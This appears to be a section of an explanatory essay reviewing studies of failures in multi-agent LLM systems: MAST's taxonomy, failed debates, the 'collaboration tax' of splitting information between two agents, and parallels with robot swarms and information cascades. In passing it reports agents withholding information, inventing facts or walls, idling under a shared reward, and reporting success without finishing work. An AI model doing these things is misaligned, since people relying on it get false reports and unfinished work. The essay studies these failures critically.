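Only two of the fourteen failure types, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, strictly require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3 percent of the labels. In one case of withheld information, an agent managing a phone app knew that the username had to be a phone number but didn't tell the agent trying to log in. A single agent can produce almost all the other failures in the table, including acting against its own reasoning, which MAST classifies as misalignment between agents.

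Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of labels on which two labellers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The human experts reached 0.88, and the language model matched them at 0.77. If chance alone would produce 80 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.77 means that they agreed on about 95 percent. But the experts had refined the definitions over repeated rounds of labelling and comparing notes. Their score shows that trained people can apply MAST consistently, and another team might still have divided the failures differently. An earlier version of the same work, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 types in four categories.

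Better instructions should prevent these failures if bad ones caused them, but in tests they helped only partly. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that only a senior agent could end a conversation, and the share of programs it built correctly rose from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. Changing the workflow so that agents kept revising until a reviewer was satisfied raised it to 40.6 percent, which still left most of the programs incorrect. These percentages are consistent with a set of 32 programs, which would mean gains of three and five programs. On HumanEval, an easier set of coding problems, the two changes added 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. A prompt with an explicit checking step improved AG2's accuracy in mathematics by about five points.

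### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) focused on debates. Teams of three, five or seven agents answered questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, or wrote code. In the first round, each agent usually answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it read the others' answers and explanations and could change its own answer. Most debates ended when the agents agreed or, if they still disagreed after five rounds, when a moderator chose an answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

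Pitre and colleagues chose six broad categories of error in advance, then had a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarize each failed debate and suggest labels. They grouped similar labels into finer types with a second model's help. Three people who had not seen the categories also read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong. Ninety-three percent of the errors they described matched one of the finer types.

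| Category | Share of failed debates | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Agreeing too early |
| Coordination | 53.0% | Bad decision by a moderator or supervisor |
| Tools and evidence | 44.5% | Not finding the evidence or misapplying it |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | Guessing |
| Communication | 14.2% | Contributing little or nothing |

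The first figure is less informative than it seems, because every debate in the sample had a second round and still ended with a wrong answer. That made a failure to recover almost guaranteed.

False agreement, in which agents agree because others do and nobody has checked the answer, is harder to assess. Pitre and colleagues found premature agreement in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. But the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. A labeller that has been told the answer was wrong is more likely to label an agreement premature.

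A further test in the same work suggests that this hindsight matters. Another model labelled 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. The debates were paired by question, with one in each pair ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. The model found premature agreement in 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes. It used a slightly stricter definition, but the even split is hard to reconcile with the 71 and 20 percent. Agents may often agree without checking and reach the right answer by luck.

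The agents' answers are better evidence because they need no interpretation. On the six question sets that didn't involve coding, the most common first answer was right in 39 percent of debates and the final answer was right in 56 percent, so debate helped overall. On ethics questions, however, debate changed 12 percent of the answers from right to wrong and only 3 percent from wrong to right.

Debating teams also often failed to adopt a minority's correct answer. When only a minority was right at the start, teams of three ended with the right answer about 41 percent of the time, teams of five 22 percent and teams of seven 12 percent. Not every set of questions had teams of seven, but when Pitre and colleagues compared teams on the same questions, correct minorities still lost more often in larger teams. In one of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting teams, criticism from other agents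 also suppressed a correct minority view.

Agents' stated confidence didn't help much to identify who was right. It averaged 89 percent at the end of debates that reached a wrong answer and 93 percent at the end of those that reached the right one. It had risen by about ten points in the debates that ended wrong and five in those that ended right.

Giving the agents evidence helped most. A search tool cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

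### Two agents with half a map each

A debate among weak models can fail because none of them knows the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tried to rule this out by choosing 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve, then dividing the information between two copies of the same model. They define the collaboration tax as

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair.

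One of their dialogues shows the four stages they divide a successful conversation into. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find a route through a building laid out on a seven-by-seven grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0. The first agent could see the left side of the floor plan and the start, at row 3, column 3. The second could see the right side and the goal, at row 2, column 6.

1. Grounding: each claim should come from something that one of the agents can see. Sun and colleagues found no invented cells in this exchange.
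2. Querying: an agent should ask for what it lacks. The first agent asked where the goal was and what the right side looked like.
3. Integration: the agents should combine both views before they propose an answer. The second agent wrote out a map of the whole floor.
4. Re-derivation: the agent that receives the proposal should work through it again before either of them commits. This didn't happen. The second agent proposed a route along row 3 to column 6 and then up to the goal, declared every cell on it open, and ended the conversation in the same message.

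The route went through row 3, column 4, where the second agent's map showed a wall. If the first agent had retraced the route on that map, it would have seen the contradiction. Sun and colleagues class this as a failure of the fourth stage, although the error arose earlier, when the second agent drew or read the map. The stage they assign is where the partner could have caught the error, which may not be where it began.

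In another example, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls that weren't on its map. It had swapped the rows and columns, so a wall at (3,1) became one at (1,3). Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. This failure is labeled an "ungrounded claim", but it was caused by the kind of geometric error that sent simulated flocks in the wrong direction.

Averaged over eleven models, the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

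| Puzzles | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Networks and family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Schedules and other constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The middle column shows a control that most research on LLM teams lacks, a single agent that had to merge the two views by itself. That agent kept 93 to 97 percent of its score. The failure is therefore collective, because at least 80 percent of the loss came from dividing the work between two agents rather than from merging the information.

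Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each stage to the prompt. Agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask a specific question, write out the combined information, and recompute the partner's answer before the conversation could end. Together, the four instructions recovered about 38 percent (±14 percentage points) of the tax. Without the instruction to recompute, the other three recovered only about 10 percent. Failure to combine information had been the best single predictor of a large tax, but agents still recovered 36 percent without that instruction, so the stage that best predicts failure is not necessarily the one to fix.

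The size of the gain is uncertain. Sun and colleagues report a gain of 0.079 in their main results, but a comparison over 31 of the puzzles shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half as much. Pairs drawn from all eleven models averaged about 0.62, so the prompts were probably tested on weaker models than most.

### What stronger models change

Nobody appears to have rerun MAST's tests with the strongest models of 2026. Its traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the debaters in Pitre and colleagues' experiments were small or old models, and one had only three billion parameters. The shares in both works therefore come from teams that few developers would build now.

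*The Collaboration Tax* comes closest to updating the earlier results, because its eleven models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their score, while GPT-5 fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869. On the scheduling and other constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may lose even less on puzzles like these. But the puzzles are small and involve only two agents, and GPT-5 scored almost perfectly alone, so these results don't establish that larger teams on longer jobs would lose as little.

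### One label, several causes

A label such as "contributed nothing" describes an agent's visible behavior, not its cause. In 46 percent of Pitre and colleagues' debates, at least one agent gave no definite answer in some round. More than a third of these non-answers were blank, and some of the blanks may have been technical faults. A blank reply resembles the behavior of the lazy agents described earlier, but those agents had learned to idle under a shared reward, and nobody had trained these debaters together. Changing the reward would not prevent the software from losing a reply.

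Formatting errors can cause many of a team's failures, and someone who knows only that the team failed might blame its coordination. *MASLab* (2025), which runs many designs for LLM teams in one framework, examined a case in which a design called AgentVerse had done unusually badly with a 14-billion-parameter model. AgentVerse begins by asking the model for a list of agents to recruit, in a fixed format. On a set of mathematics problems, 57 percent of the failures occurred because some output was in the wrong format and the team never produced a final answer.

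The categories also don't translate well from one taxonomy to another. When Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared three of their failures with MAST, two fitted. The third, in which agents told to reach agreement drifted towards the middle of their forecasts, matched no single type. They wrote that the nearest was "state desynchronization", but none of MAST's fourteen types has that name.

Most of the labels don't show whether the team had anything to do with the failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on LLM agents, most of which weren't about teams. Single agents made up missing values when they should have asked for them. In long sessions, they forgot the goal and kept repeating steps that had already failed. These failures match several of the most common types in MAST, including the most common one. To find out whether a team caused such a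 failure, researchers have to give one agent the same job and information, as Sun and colleagues did.

### Failures with a robot precedent

Oscillation is the robot failure that best matches what happens in teams of LLM agents. In about 26 percent of the failed debates, the group kept switching or splitting between answers. The agents all revise at once after reading the same previous round, so two agents that each find the other convincing can swap answers and then swap back, like the robots that kept advancing and backing up in the corridor. The 26 percent also includes groups that merely stayed divided, so the share in livelock is unknown.

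A supervisor reduced oscillation in the debates, much as an order of precedence frees the robots, but debates with a supervisor failed just as often overall. This is probably because the two groups have different goals. Robots stuck in a corridor can both get where they are going once one gives way, whereas a debate that stops oscillating may still settle on a wrong answer.

The parallel is weaker for loss of shared direction. Pitre and colleagues found that about 27 percent of failed debates drifted or changed course without a stable common direction, which seems similar to robots pushing a box from several sides. A light that all the robots could see solved their problem, but LLM agents usually have the goal in writing from the start and still drift, as single agents also do in long sessions. Repeated steps can look like livelock, but they are an individual failure if the agent also repeats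 itself when working alone.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that groups of language models can amplify errors much as robot swarms do, except that the errors spread through meaning instead of physical contact. They proposed this as a framework and hadn't yet tested it. The distinction is still useful because most of the failures with no clear robot precedent depend on language.

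### Failures without one

Invented facts are the clearest example. A robot's sensor can give a false reading, and robots can evolve to send misleading light signals, but none of the robots in the earlier sections could make up a reason to believe its reading. About 18 percent of the failed debates rested on weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence. The search tool's large effect suggests that many debates failed because the agents lacked facts rather than because they coordinated poorly.

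Agreement without checking has only a distant parallel in robot swarms. The honest robots that voted on the colour of a floor each measured a different part of it, so their agreement was evidence. LLM agents that have read each other's answers no longer provide separate evidence. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, teams that agreed in the first round, before seeing each other's answers, were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for teams that needed more rounds. Part of that gap must be because teams agree sooner on easier questions.

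Economists worked out the danger in 1992, when Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another, and each has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. An agent follows its own evidence unless one answer is already ahead by two, in which case it copies that answer, and so does everyone after it. The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they split, the next two are in the same position as the first two were. In a long queue, the chance of settling on the wrong answer is therefore

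0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16,

however many agents join. If 25 agents voted separately, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, the agents answered simultaneously, so the model fits them only loosely, but it explains why more agents don't help once they start copying.

In ChatDev, the agent playing the product officer sometimes misread its role and made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. Such failures were rare, at 1.5 percent of MAST's labels. They have no counterpart in most robot swarms, where the robots are interchangeable, and human organizations are a closer comparison.

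Stopping too early and not knowing when to stop are a larger problem, together making up nearly 19 percent of MAST's labels. The robots in the earlier experiments seldom had to decide that a job was finished, because the researchers ended the trial after a set time or when the box arrived. Computer networks do face this problem, because no single machine can see whether all the others have finished. In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method in which each machine reports back to the one that gave it work, and the first machine declares the job finished only when every report is in. Such a report shows that an agent has stopped working, but a language model can stop and report success without finishing the work.
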